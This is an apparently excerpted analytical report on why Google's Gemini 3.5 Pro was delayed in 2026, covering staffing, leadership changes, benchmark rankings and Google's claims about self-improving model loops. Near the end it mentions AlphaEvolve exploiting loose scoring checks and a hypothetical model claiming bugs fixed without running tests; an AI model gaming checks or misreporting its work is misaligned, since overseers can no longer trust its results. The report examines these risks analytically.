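| Cai, for Reuters | August 12 | Seven people with knowledge of Gemini's development | It declined to comment on the claims about computing power, disagreements and bureaucracy |
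| Wall Street Journal, relayed by Shao | By September 3 | Shao gives no number | Shao gives none |

These numbers add up to 27, but there may be fewer separate witnesses, because the same employee may have talked to more than one reporter. People who have left a company, or are unhappy there, may also be more willing to talk about its problems.

The best-supported explanation is that Google started too late on coding. Three engineers told Nolan that the company had not prioritized it. One of them traced the mistake to the summer of 2025, when Google was busy protecting its search traffic and competing with OpenAI's ChatGPT. A Google DeepMind employee who worked on training gave Axios nearly the same account. According to Search Engine Journal, Pichai said in May that Google was "a bit behind" on agentic coding and linked this to its lack of a coding product like those that give its competitors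 data.

Such a product is useful for training because programmers accept, correct or reject what the model writes, and the developer can learn from those reactions where the model fails. Google also restricted its own employees' early use of Gemini to write or analyse code because it feared that proprietary code would leak into the training data, according to 杨 in *谷歌大跌5%！*, a Chinese financial news site's account of the Bloomberg report. Google later relaxed the rule, but by then it had missed many chances to experiment.

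Flash gained 28 points on DeepSWE between May and August, so weak coding data cannot be the whole explanation. Google had evidently found ways to teach a smaller model to write better code, but by then it may have struggled to get enough extra benefit from using the same methods on a larger model.

A second possible cause is a shortage of computing power. Cai described a shortage even within Google's most advanced research, which reportedly had first claim on the company's chips. Two of his sources said that limited capacity and disagreements among Gemini's many project leaders had left fewer resources for areas such as coding. Pichai told analysts in July that Google would expand its infrastructure to ease constraints on chips for both training and products. Such constraints would affect a large model most, because each experiment on it takes more computing power. None of this establishes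 how much computing power 3.5 Pro lacked.

Some employees blamed the size of Google's business. According to 杨, releasing a model involves several layers of stakeholders because Google has to fit Gemini into Search, Maps, YouTube and many other products. Former employees compared the task to boiling an ocean. Four of Cai's sources also said bureaucracy made Google slower than its rivals to release models.

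Bureaucracy is a poor explanation for a delay that affected only Pro, though it may well have slowed Gemini in general. Google released three Flash models in 43 days that summer, and Flash was the line it had built into Search and the Gemini app. Search Engine Journal noted that Google had never said 3.5 Pro would replace Flash in AI Mode. If fitting models into products were the main obstacle, it should have delayed Flash at least as much.

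Competition between Google's coding tools could have hurt Pro more directly. Google Cloud, Google DeepMind and the Android team were each building tools for developers, and some consumer product teams were also involved. Former employees told Bloomberg that rival factions and engineers who thought people should still write important code had hampered Brin's push for faster progress. Separate projects divide staff, computing power and probably the records of how programmers use the tools.

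Google was trying to fix this. The Next Web reported that Kavukcuoglu was working to unite the internal tools and that Sebastian Borgeaud, a research engineer, led a new coding team at Google DeepMind. Google also said that AI now generated 75% of its code. That figure suggests resistance to AI-written code was no longer widespread, but it is little evidence that Gemini could handle long programming jobs on its own. Google let only teams doing cutting-edge research use Anthropic's Claude.

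Axios reported that poor morale was contributing to the delays. Some of its sources linked the low morale to an April agreement that let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks. Others blamed their burnout on being one step behind competitors. An engineer told Nolan about working 60-hour weeks for a long time because there was so much to do.

Google told Axios that a smaller share of its AI staff had left in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, and that more than 90% of people accepted its offers of AI jobs. These figures are good evidence against a mass exodus, but they do not measure morale, and a company with low turnover can still lose a few people who are very hard to replace. It is also unclear whether exhaustion slowed the researchers' progress or whether missed deadlines and stronger rivals exhausted them. Several of the people interviewed described the latter.

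### Who left, and what changed in August

Google lost several prominent researchers in June, the month it had promised to release 3.5 Pro. Noam Shazeer, a co-leader of Gemini, went to OpenAI. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, went to Anthropic, as did his AlphaFold colleagues Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel. Alex Turner, a safety researcher, resigned over the Pentagon agreement.

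A larger change followed on August 5, when Pichai and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chief executive of Google DeepMind, told employees in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis would hand over the day-to-day running of the laboratory. He became its chair and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, and continued to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company.

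Kavukcuoglu became senior vice president of Google DeepMind, reporting to Pichai. He took charge of Gemini model development, frontier AI research, and the Gemini app and developer teams, and he remained Google's chief AI architect. He did not receive Hassabis's old title of chief executive.

The same memos announced the departures of Jeff Dean, who was founding Discovery Loop, and Sanjay Ghemawat, another senior Google engineer. Cai confirmed that Oriol Vinyals, who had been one of Gemini's original technical leaders with Dean, was also leaving. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, named Quoc Le as the fourth member of the group. That matches Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026), which mentions Dean and three colleagues. A Google spokesperson told Axios that Dean's departure and Hassabis's change of role were not connected, although the company announced them on the same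 day.

The reorganisation changed Gemini's management less than the new titles suggest. Peers wrote in *What Google’s AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession* that Kavukcuoglu had already been running the laboratory day to day. Five of Cai's sources said that he had taken over supervising model development more than a year earlier. The change is hard to interpret as a punishment for 3.5 Pro, because Google left Gemini in the hands of the executive who had overseen it throughout the delay.

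Kavukcuoglu gained the final say on major decisions, and senior managers in Google's cloud business expected his appointment to ease their disputes with the laboratory over chips, according to one of Cai's sources. Google also moved several nontechnical teams from Google DeepMind to the parent organisation. Engineers told Nolan that power was shifting from London to Google's headquarters in California. Google disputed this and said the laboratory would keep its separate leadership and research autonomy.

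The August departures came after Google had missed its dates in June and July, so they cannot have caused those delays. They did not halt releases either, since Google released 3.7 Flash eight days later. The June departures are harder to judge because they happened while Google was trying to finish the model. SemiAnalysis blamed Google's decline partly on the many departures from its reinforcement-learning teams. But no reporter identified any work on 3.5 Pro that stalled because someone had left, and Bloomberg's sources said that frustration over Google's competitive position was driving people out.

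### Whether Google chose to fall behind

Alberto Romero gave a very different explanation in *The Actual Reason Why Google “Fell Out” of the AI Race*, published in his newsletter, The Algorithmic Bridge. He argued that Google had withdrawn from the race rather than lost it. In his account, OpenAI and Anthropic are betting that coding agents will automate AI research, while Hassabis considers that a detour or even a dead end and was steering Google towards world models, which learn to simulate how the real world behaves. If so, Google's coding model was weak because the company was not trying very hard to build a strong one.

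Romero called this informed speculation. It rests partly on the idea that Google is too rich and capable to have done so badly by accident. He considered 3.6 Flash's position on the Intelligence Index unacceptable for such a company and concluded that something very big must explain it. But large companies often fall behind because they misjudge a market or divide their efforts among rival teams, and Google employees described both problems.

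Turing Post's *Denouncing Bullshit* disputed the theory, arguing that Pichai and the company's founders, not Hassabis, controlled Google's strategy, and that Google was visibly trying to catch up. Brin had written a memo telling staff to "urgently bridge the gap in agentic execution", and Google had moved Jumper onto its special coding team before he left.

The newsletter also revisited an interview that Romero had used. In it, Hassabis said he spent most of his research time on world models, but he also listed agents among his research areas and described Gemini as a key component of an eventual artificial general intelligence. These views don't imply that he wanted to abandon coding agents.

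Some of Turing Post's evidence is weaker than the rest. It cited Alphabet's plan to invest $195–205 billion in 2026, but data centres also serve Search and cloud customers, so Alphabet might spend nearly as much even if it had given up on coding agents. It also cited a remark about risking bankruptcy to win the race, which people attribute second-hand to Larry Page, Google's other co-founder. The memo and the staff transfers are much better evidence because they concern the work that Romero thought Google had abandoned.

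Cai's investigation, published soon afterwards, also supports Turing Post's explanation. Two of his sources said that Hassabis had reduced his role in managing Gemini shortly after the project began in 2023, so his scientific preferences probably did not determine its coding performance three years later. Another said that Brin had been pushing resources towards recursive self-improvement, the goal that Romero believed Google had rejected. Google had also promised customers a flagship for June and was still testing it in August, which suggests that it had not stopped competing.

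Romero was right that choices had put Google in this position, but the choice engineers described to Nolan and Axios was more ordinary than the one he proposed. In 2025 Google put search and chat ahead of coding because ChatGPT threatened its main business. By April 2026, a month before it promised customers 3.5 Pro, Google was trying to reverse that decision.

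## How far behind its rivals Google was in September 2026

Without 3.5 Pro, Google had to compete at the top of the rankings with a Flash model. *Gemini Takes the Lead* reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview topped the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index on its release in February. By late July, Google had no model in the top ten, and in early September its best model ranked tenth. How far it trailed its rivals depends heavily on the version of the Index, because Artificial Analysis changed the tests twice in the four days after the Fortune article.

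### How the Intelligence Index works

Artificial Analysis runs every model through the same tests and takes a weighted average of the results, on a scale from 0 to 100. On most tests, the score is the share of tasks the model gets right on its first attempt. In two tests of office work, AI judges compare the output of different models, and the firm converts the resulting Elo ratings to the same scale.

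The table compares the weights that Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced in June with those it announced on September 7. The June weights still applied when Google released 3.8 Flash.

| Test | What the model has to do | Weight from June (v4.1) | Weight from September 7 (v4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Work on office projects lasting several weeks | – | 15% |
| GDPval-AA v2 | Do tasks from 44 occupations | 20% | 10% |
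| τ³-Banking | Serve simulated bank customers | 14% | – |
| AutomationBench-AA | Run workflows across business software | – | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench | Complete jobs at a command line | 16% (v2.1) | 10% (v4.0) |
| SciCode | Write scientific code | 8% | 10% |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | Recall facts | 8% | 10% |
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | Admit ignorance instead of guessing | 4% | 5% |
| GDP.pdf | Answer questions about long professional documents | – | 10% |
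| AA-LCR | Reason over long texts | 6% | 5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer very hard academic questions | 12% | 10% |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer advanced science questions | 6% | – |
| CritPt | Solve physics research problems | 6% | 10% |

A point on the Index is one hundredth of the maximum weighted score, and a model can earn it in many ways. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored three points higher than 3.7 Flash. Its largest gain was 12 percentage points on τ³-Banking, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google has released Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026). That test had a weight of 14%, so it contributed about 1.7 of the three points (12 × 0.14). Artificial Analysis cut the test's weight to 5% two days after the release and dropped the test three days later.

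Scores from different versions of the Index are not comparable. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave 3.5 Flash 55 points in May but 50 in July because it had switched to harder tests. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, who republishes the scores, records the date of each download for this reason. Globaia, which charts AI progress, stopped using the Index in November because version 5 re-scored only the newest models, which interrupted the series of scores going back to 2023.

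### Google's rank from July to September

On July 17, Artificial Analysis (2026) counted six laboratories with a model that scored above 50: Anthropic (60), OpenAI (59), the Chinese company Moonshot AI (57), Grok's maker SpaceXAI (54), and Z AI and Meta (51 each). Google was just outside this group with a score of 50, and the release of 3.6 Flash four days later did not change that. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026), the new model took half as long per task as 3.5 Flash but had the same score. AI普瑞斯Pro (2026), in *谷歌发布三款新模型，Gemini 3.5 Pro再度跳票*, a Chinese account of a Business Insider report, noted that no Google model was in the top ten that day.

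Google's distance from first place shrank from ten points in July to seven in September. Artificial Analysis scored 3.7 Flash at 56 in August and 3.8 Flash at 59 on September 2. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released on September 1, scored 66, the highest result that Artificial Analysis (2026) had measured. Artificial Analysis (2026) changed its graders on August 6, but this hardly affects the comparison because it raised the scores of both 3.6 Flash and Anthropic's earlier Claude Fable 5 by about two points.

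Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 on the same day as 3.8 Flash, which prompted the post by its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, that Shao quoted: "I really hate to say it, but…gemini who?" Meta's best model had already been one point ahead of Google's in July (51 to 50) and August (57 to 56), so the overtaking was less sudden than the remark suggested. According to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026), the version on general sale scored 61, and a more powerful setting, available only to Meta's partners, scored 62. Meta's lead over Google was therefore two or three points.

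Tenth place also overstates how far behind 3.8 Flash was, because only three points separated it from third place and three of the models above it came from Anthropic. When Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked laboratories instead of models on September 4, Google came seventh, behind the same six companies as in July.

The gap looks larger when measured in time. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, and that model still scored 62 on this version of the Index in early September. Google had reached only 59 by then, so by this measure it was at least twelve weeks behind Anthropic.

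### The same models on harder tests

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, the day of the Fortune article. Willison (2026) quoted its first score on the Artificial Analysis index, 61, which was two points above 3.8 Flash. Four days later, Artificial Analysis introduced a new version of the index, on which Astra scored 53, tying with Fable 5.1 for first place, and 3.8 Flash scored about 41. The change to the index widened the gap from two points to about 12, although neither model had a new version.

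The 41 is inferred from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), published on September 30. The article gives the new Google model 53 points, 12 more than 3.8 Flash and 23 more than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which implies scores of about 41 and 30. It also reports Astra's 53. The firm used version 4.3 throughout that period, with small patches that did not change Astra's rounded score, so these scores are comparable with one another. The 59 that 3.8 Flash scored at launch is not comparable with any of them.

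| Model at its highest setting | Score in early September (v4.1.1) | Cost per task (v4.1.1) | Score later in September (v4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | $3.76 | 53 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | $2.34 | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 62 | $3.14 | 50 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 62 | No price announced | 48 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61 | – | 53 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | $0.95 | 47 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 | $0.58 | 41 |
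| GPT-5.6 Terra | 57 | $0.53 | 42 |

Every model lost points on the harder tests, but 3.8 Flash lost 18, more than any other model in the table. GPT-5.6 Terra, a cheaper OpenAI model that had been two points behind it, was now one point ahead.

Much of the change probably comes from AA-Briefcase. On that test, 3.7 Flash had an Elo rating of 1132 in August, while Fable 5.1 had 1694 at the start of September. Artificial Analysis now converts these ratings by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000, so the difference of 562 comes to about four points on the Index (562 ÷ 2,000 × 15). The estimate is rough because the firm has since recalibrated the ratings, and 3.8 Flash may have done better than 3.7 Flash.

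The old Terminal-Bench also no longer separated the best models. Fable 5.1 scored 91.4% on it, and Google reported 89.4% for 3.8 Flash. On the new version, Astra scored 59.1%, Fable 5.1 52.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 39.9%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored about 4%, which helps explain why its total fell from 46 in June to 30.

Another possibility is that Google had trained Flash with well-known public tests in mind, but it seems more likely that Flash was good at moderately difficult work and fell behind as the tasks got harder. 3.7 Flash had led AutomationBench-AA in August, and Artificial Analysis keeps the tasks in that test private. On September 4, the firm doubled the weight of tests with private questions or answers to 40%, then raised it to 45%, to make tuning for public tests less useful.

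The harder tests are the better guide to whether Google was at the frontier, but a ranking based on them can change quickly. On version 5, which followed in October, the tie for first place became a seven-point gap. Artificial Analysis scored Astra at 57, and its *Claude Fable 5.1* lists that model at 50. Wang's lead did not last either. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* gives that model 37 points, below the median for comparable models, and recommends a newer one from Meta.

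### What customers got for the money

Artificial Analysis calculates cost per task by dividing what it spends on running the whole Index by the number of tasks. At launch, 3.8 Flash scored four points lower than Claude Opus 5 and cost a quarter as much per task. It scored seven points lower than Fable 5.1 and cost less than a sixth as much.

The firm placed 3.8 Flash on the Pareto frontier for intelligence and cost, which means that no other model both scored higher and cost less. But in the firm's own figures for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, published the same day, the version on general sale scored 61 at $0.55 per task, which was a higher score than 3.8 Flash's at three cents less. The firm also used Google's introductory discount in its calculation. At full price, 3.8 Flash would cost about $1.16 per task, more than GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored two points higher.

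Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives a cost per task of $3.26 for Astra and $7.63 for Fable 5.1. Both models had the same price per token, apart from stored input, but Astra wrote only about a third as many tokens. These figures come from newer tests that are more expensive to run, so Astra's $3.26 isn't directly comparable with Flash's $0.58 from the earlier tests. The change of tests doubled Fable 5.1's cost from $3.76 and raised Terra's 2.6-fold to $1.40. If Flash's cost rose by a similar factor, it would have been about $1.20 to $1.50 per task, less than half of Astra's.

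But Google also faced cheaper competition. GLM-5.3-Flash, an open model from Z AI, scored 42 on the newer tests at $0.25 per task. Google was not one of the four laboratories with models on the cost frontier on September 7.

Google's own comparisons were more flattering. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google launches two Gemini 3.8 models with cutting-edge reasoning capabilities* (2026), 3.8 Flash outperforms Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on nine of the 16 tests Google reported. Google said the model beat most larger frontier models on DeepSWE at a fraction of the cost, and was also ahead of frontier models on Vals Finance Agent V2, a financial test, and Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, lists two biology tests on which the model beat Opus 5: LABBench2 (86.2% to 84.2%) and the harder half of BioMysteryBench (56.5% to 49.4%).

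These results are compatible with a lower overall rank, because Google chose the tests and a count of wins gives each test the same weight. Independent testing also provides some support for Flash's strength in particular kinds of work. Artificial Analysis tested whether models could answer questions about spreadsheets and documents correctly five times in a row, and 3.7 Flash came first with 60%, ahead of Opus 5 with 54%.

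Comparing scores from different testers can be misleading. On GDP.pdf, Google's figures put GPT-5.6 Sol at 40.0%, but Artificial Analysis measured 28.2% for the same model, so the two sets of tests evidently differed in difficulty or grading. Google's figure of 35.0% for 3.8 Flash therefore does not show that it was better than Astra, which Artificial Analysis scored at 33.2% on September 4.

### A second measure

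The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, can compare models that did not all take the same tests. Epoch uses the models that took several benchmarks to estimate how difficult each benchmark is, and fits one score to each model. Globaia explains that the scale is arbitrary, with GPT-5 fixed at 150, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. Earlier scores can also shift by a few points when Epoch adds new data.

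Google had been slipping on this measure before the summer. Epoch AI's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* gives that model a score of 156, which ranked third of 161 models when Google released it in February. Epoch AI gives 3.5 Flash 155, which ranked ninth of 188 in May. The one-point difference between them is too small to matter. An OpenAI model from December 2025 already had 157.

Epoch AI found that the best ECI score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's o3 scored 147 in April 2025, so at that rate the best score would have been about 166 in early September 2026. Gemini 3.5 Flash would then be 11 points, or roughly nine months, behind. The lag would be shorter for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which was a better model, but the leading models in September may have scored above the trend, putting Google further behind. The estimate is uncertain, but it suggests a longer lag than the three-month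 minimum from the older version of the Index.

### Impatient users and the case for Flash

Astra and Fable 5.1 also made Gemini's most devoted users impatient. TechRadar's *‘I also want to feel the frontier’*, published on September 8, took its title from a Reddit thread and drew mainly on Reddit posts. It was about a presumed Gemini 4 Pro, not the overdue 3.5 Pro. In one thread, a user joked that Google would now cancel 4 Pro and make everyone wait for 4.5 Pro. Another imagined Google announcing its most ambitious pretraining run yet, this time for Gemini 4.5, and a third added "Here's another few Flash models" to the imagined announcement.

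TechRadar made clear that Google had not cancelled anything and that these were only theories. Its headline about users starting to doubt that the model would ever appear overstates what a handful of jokes and complaints can show. People who post in a Gemini forum are also unusually interested in new models. Other users in the same threads defended Google. Some called 3.8 Flash excellent, and several praised its coding and its value for money. One advised keeping subscriptions to all three services. Another preferred Gemini for its Android integration and for NotebookLM, Google's tool for working with documents.

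The article's most interesting argument was that a fast, cheap model built into Search, Android and Workspace (Google's office software) could be worth much more to the company than a few months at the top of a benchmark. This is plausible because most requests to these products are easy. A person who wants an email summarized gains nothing from a model that can also solve physics research problems, but notices if the answer takes a minute. Google pays for the computing on every request, so even a small saving per answer is valuable at its scale. Users who like the surrounding products also have a reason to stay when another company's model is better.

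The argument is weaker for customers who buy a model to do difficult work. A cheap model can still be the better choice if it sometimes succeeds and a computer can check the result, because the customer can run it again after a failure. Suppose Flash completes a task in 10% of attempts at $0.58 each, while Fable 5.1 completes it in 50% at $3.76. If attempts are independent and checking is free, Flash costs $5.80 per success on average and Fable $7.52. But if each attempt also takes $20 of a person's time to review, Flash costs about $206 per success and Fable about $48.

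Earlier in the year, according to AI普瑞斯Pro, Pichai said that some companies had nearly used up their annual token budgets by mid-year and could save a lot by combining Flash with frontier models. But in September, a customer who followed that advice would have had to buy the frontier model from one of Google's competitors, because the largest Gemini model on sale, 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 11 points below Flash.

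## What Google said about models that improve themselves

The main evidence for Fortune's claim about recursive self-improvement was Google's launch post for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which covers the subject in half a sentence. Google wrote that agents working in long loops had "further accelerated" both 3.8 models, and that it had designed these loops to "recursively evaluate and refine the underlying models". The phrase "recursive self-improvement" does not appear in the post, and Google did not predict when it might achieve it.

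The wording is weaker than it first sounds. "Accelerated" could mean that the loops shortened the work or that they made the models better in the same time. "Designed to" describes the purpose of the loops, not their result. "Recursively" can simply mean that a procedure works on its own earlier output, as programmers use the term. A loop that tests a model, adjusts it and tests it again fits that description even if the agent running it never gets any better. Recursive self-improvement would require the improved model to take over the work and do it better than its predecessor, and Google did not say this had happened.

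Google did not clearly credit the loops with the model's gains either. In the next sentence, it attributed the improvements in coding and reasoning to "a number of innovations" and named only one, the training in cybersecurity. The loops may be among the unnamed ones. Still, Shao was right that Google's claim was more direct than those it had made for earlier Flash models, because it was about refining Gemini itself.

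Shunyu Yao, the Google DeepMind researcher Shao quoted, went further on X, calling 3.8 Flash "one small step for model, one giant leap for RSI." The line is a joke based on Neil Armstrong's words on the Moon, so it is weak technical evidence. The "small step" does match the benchmarks, on which 3.8 Flash was a modest and uneven improvement over 3.7 Flash. If Yao meant the "giant leap" seriously, it was in how Google made the model. A researcher at Google could know about that, but outsiders could not check it.

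### What Google's leaders expected

Google's leaders had been talking about self-improvement since the spring, which gives Shao's summary somewhat better support. In April, according to a report by The Information that Shao relayed, Sergey Brin told employees that stronger coding models were a step towards AI that could improve itself. Brin wanted Google's models to become "primary developers" of code. Google was therefore trying to catch up in coding partly to speed up its own research, as well as to win back customers.

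Gemini's four leaders discussed the same prospect in May, on the day Google released 3.5 Flash. In *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*, an edited transcript published by The Transcript Desk, Kavukcuoglu said researchers were already using the models in their own work. He predicted that Google would start relying on the models to improve components of Gemini, at least in experiments, and would probably be discussing the results within a year. Jeff Dean expected agents to generate significant components of the models "under the guidance of our researchers". The transcript's speaker labels are not fully reliable, as the same joke about having twins appears under Oriol Vinyals's name in one place and Noam Shazeer's in another. But nobody in the conversation disagreed with the prediction.

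Google published its sentence about loops refining the models only 106 days later. Either the work had gone faster than Kavukcuoglu expected, or the loops were the kind of experiment he had described in May. The second explanation fits Google's cautious wording better.

The four also discussed distillation, a much older method of using one model to build another. Vinyals said that Google had transferred Pro's intelligence to Flash in generation after generation, using one very good "teacher" model and one "student". His account makes it more likely that Google distilled Gemini 3 Flash from Gemini 3 Pro, which the model cards leave open. In an early project, Vinyals and his colleagues trained 50 models on 300 million images and distilled them into one, which was more accurate than any single model they could have trained on the raw data.

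"AI helps to build AI" is too broad a definition of recursive self-improvement because it includes distillation. The student model is cheaper to run than its teacher and can be surprisingly good, but distillation does not by itself produce a better teacher for the next round. Researchers still have to find ways to make the next large model stronger.

### Three loops and what they changed

Shao compared the September claim with two earlier ones, both from captions to demonstrations in Google's launch posts. The May loop, which used builder and player agents, changed only a video game. Google called it a "rapid self-improvement loop", its boldest term, although this case had the least to do with improving AI.

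The August demonstration came closer, because it involved changing a model, though not Gemini. Google showed 3.7 Flash helping to train a robotics model in a "3 agent graph loop" so that the robot would learn faster. Google DeepMind described the same demonstration as a way to "speed up the training loop". "Graph" presumably refers to how the agents passed work to one another, but Google did not explain in either caption what each agent did. The loop would be recursive only if the robotics model could in turn help to build a better Gemini, and nothing suggests that it could.

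Only the September loops refined Gemini. The same post also demonstrates the May type of loop, in which 3.8 Flash built a game about a wizard in a castle from a simple prompt with "a looping instruction".

The order of these announcements doesn't show how fast Google's own use of such loops was advancing. The first two, about a game and then a robot, advertised what customers could do with Flash, while the third was a remark about Google's internal work on Gemini. Google's researchers were already using Gemini to build Gemini when the company showed the game in May.

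### Inside a loop that refines a model

This kind of loop would probably automate what Gemini's researchers already did by hand. In the May conversation, Dean described a team where many people run small experiments, present the results and combine the promising ones. The table shows what an automated version could look like and how much of it Google confirmed.

| Step | What it could involve | What Google said about the 3.8 loops |
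|---|---|---|
| Propose a change | An agent edits the training data, the rules for scoring answers or the training code | Nothing, although "refine" implies that something changed |
| Run a trial | Software trains a copy of the model with the change | Nothing |
| Score the result | The copy attempts a set of test tasks | The loops "evaluate" the models |
| Keep or reject the change | An agent or a person compares the copy with the original | The loops "refine" the models, but Google did not say who decides |
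| Repeat | The next round starts from the improved version | The loops are "long-running" and work "recursively" |

Google confirmed that the loops evaluate, refine and repeat, but the trial runs and the kinds of change are inferences. The agents may have done no more than find weaknesses and write new practice tasks, which people then used in an ordinary training run.

Suppose an agent finds that a model often reports that a bug is fixed without running the tests. The agent writes several hundred practice tasks that give credit only when the tests pass, and software trains a copy of the model on them. The original solves 61% of a separate set of 1,000 tasks, and the copy solves 64%. The next step in the loop is to determine whether the three-point gain reflects a real improvement or chance.

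The measured gains may not be real. A score of 61% on 1,000 tasks has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points (√(0.61 × 0.39 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.015). If agents tried 100 changes that made no difference, the best of them would appear to gain nearly four points by luck. A loop that keeps the highest score will therefore collect lucky results and build on them. Retesting the winners on fresh tasks solves much of this problem but uses more computing power.

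Mostafa Dehghani, a Google DeepMind researcher who has worked on Gemini, considers evaluation a critical obstacle to self-improvement, according to the automatically generated interview notes in Video Highlight's *AI is Already Building AI*. Teams make rapid progress when they have a concrete measure of success and struggle without one. Dehghani also warns about model collapse, in which models trained on the output of other models become too specialised and lose general ability. A reliable way of checking answers reduces that risk.

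Programming has such a check, so loops like Google's should work best on coding, where 3.8 Flash made some of its clearest gains. But Google had also spent months moving people and computing power to coding, which would have produced the same pattern without any loops.

Errors also accumulate over long loops. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake, it completes 100 steps only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Dehghani made a similar argument about long tasks in general. An agent that finds and fixes its mistakes will do much better, so the self-checking that makes 3.8 Flash expensive for customers could make it more useful for research.

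Agents also have to wait for software tools and training runs. In the May conversation, one of the Gemini leaders said that tools built for people would become the bottleneck, so an agent might spend 29 and a half days of a 30-day task waiting. If a training experiment takes one day to set up and three days to run, an agent that sets it up instantly saves only a quarter of the time.

Google's claim is hard to interpret because the company did not disclose how much of the work people did. Agents that choose what to try and judge the results are doing research, but if people make those decisions and the agents only run the tests, the loop is closer to ordinary automation. Google also did not disclose how much computing power the loops used, so it is unclear whether they found improvements efficiently or by trying a huge number of changes.

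The most important figure Google left out is the gain over a run without the loops. Google could have given two teams the same starting model, time and computing power, and let only one of them use the agents. Without such a comparison, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the 8.4-point rise on DeepSWE came from the loops, the cybersecurity training or the extra tokens that 3.8 Flash uses. The model cards contain too little about training to show this.

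### AlphaEvolve, an earlier loop with published results

Google had been much more open about an earlier system, AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025. It is an agent that improves computer programs through a process loosely modelled on evolution. *AlphaEvolve* (2025), by Alexander Novikov and colleagues, explains the agent's method and results.

A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and writes a second program that scores the results. AlphaEvolve then shows Gemini some of its earlier attempts and their scores, and Gemini proposes edits. The scoring program runs each new version, and the system stores the good ones for later rounds. It keeps some variety among the stored programs because a version with a mediocre score may contain an idea that leads to a better one. The 2025 system used Gemini 2.0 Flash to produce many ideas quickly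 and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones.

Google used AlphaEvolve to find a new rule for assigning jobs to machines in its data centres, where a machine can run out of memory while much of its processing power sits idle. The rule recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources on average. AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel, a small program that performs a basic operation on an AI chip, by 23%. Google used that kernel to train Gemini, and the speedup reduced total training time by 1%.

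The 23% speedup saved only 1% of training time because the program was a small part of training. A program that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time (1 − 1/1.23), so it must have accounted for only about 5% of training time before the change. Ten successive savings of 1% would shorten training by less than 10%. AlphaEvolve also sped up FlashAttention, a widely used program for one of the main operations in language models, by up to 32.5%, but Google did not report an overall saving for Gemini from that change.

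AlphaEvolve is therefore a real but limited case of Gemini helping to train Gemini. It changed the code around the model, and people chose the problems and wrote the scoring programs. Novikov and colleagues wrote that the gains were moderate and took months to feed back into the next version of AlphaEvolve. When they tested the system without important parts, including the evolutionary search, it performed worse. Google published no such comparison for the 3.8 loops.

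*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), by Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and colleagues, later tested AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known results on most of them and improved on several. It was also good at exploiting flaws in the scoring programs, such as finding solutions that passed only because a check was too loose. An agent that refines models could exploit flaws in a benchmark in the same way, and the error would be harder to spot than in mathematics.

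These results come from models several generations older than 3.8 Flash, so they are a poor guide to what Google's agents could do in September 2026. Google's language also changed. Its *Listen to a discussion on how AI can power scientific breakthroughs* (2025) presented AlphaEvolve and AlphaFold as scientific innovations. A year later, Google's executives described AI that helps build AI as the future of their industry, and some of what they now called self-improvement may have been work the company had been doing for a while.

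### The investment argument

In August 2026, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, called RSI a "key part of the investment thesis" at a summit at the University of California, Berkeley, according to The Information. Amir Efrati, who wrote the report, had heard researchers use the term since early 2023 but said companies had begun using it in public only in the preceding weeks.

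Sekhon conceded that AI did not yet bring in enough revenue to support the industry's capital spending. The Next Web's *A DeepMind exec finally said what the trillion-dollar AI spend is for* reported this alongside figures from Alphabet's accounts. The company had spent $44.9 billion on capital projects in one quarter, roughly twice as much as a year earlier, and its free cash flow had been negative for the first time, at about −$5.9 billion.

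The argument has the structure of a bet. Let *C* be the cost of the investment, *A* its value if AI remains an ordinary product, *R* its value if RSI arrives, and *p* the probability that it does. The investment is worthwhile on average if

*p* × *R* + (1 − *p*) × *A* > *C*.

If an investment costs 200 and would be worth 150 without RSI and 1,000 with it, it pays off on average when the chance of RSI is above about 6%. If it would be worth only 300 with RSI, the chance must be above 33%. Investors can therefore justify almost any budget by assuming a large enough payoff, and nobody has a good way to estimate it.

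Sekhon may also have been too pessimistic about the ordinary business. Companies build data centres before they can earn money from them, so revenue trails spending during a rapid expansion. Google Cloud already had more than $500 billion in unfilled orders. These orders don't guarantee a profit, but they are a reason to doubt that the spending makes sense only if RSI arrives.

In support of the bet, Sekhon said there were already "the makings of RSI" and compared AI to steam engines, which helped build the next steam engines. The comparison fits the kind of help AI was giving in 2026. Steam engines powered the factories that made better engines, but people designed each generation, and the improvement took many decades. The bet on RSI depends on machines doing the design work too.

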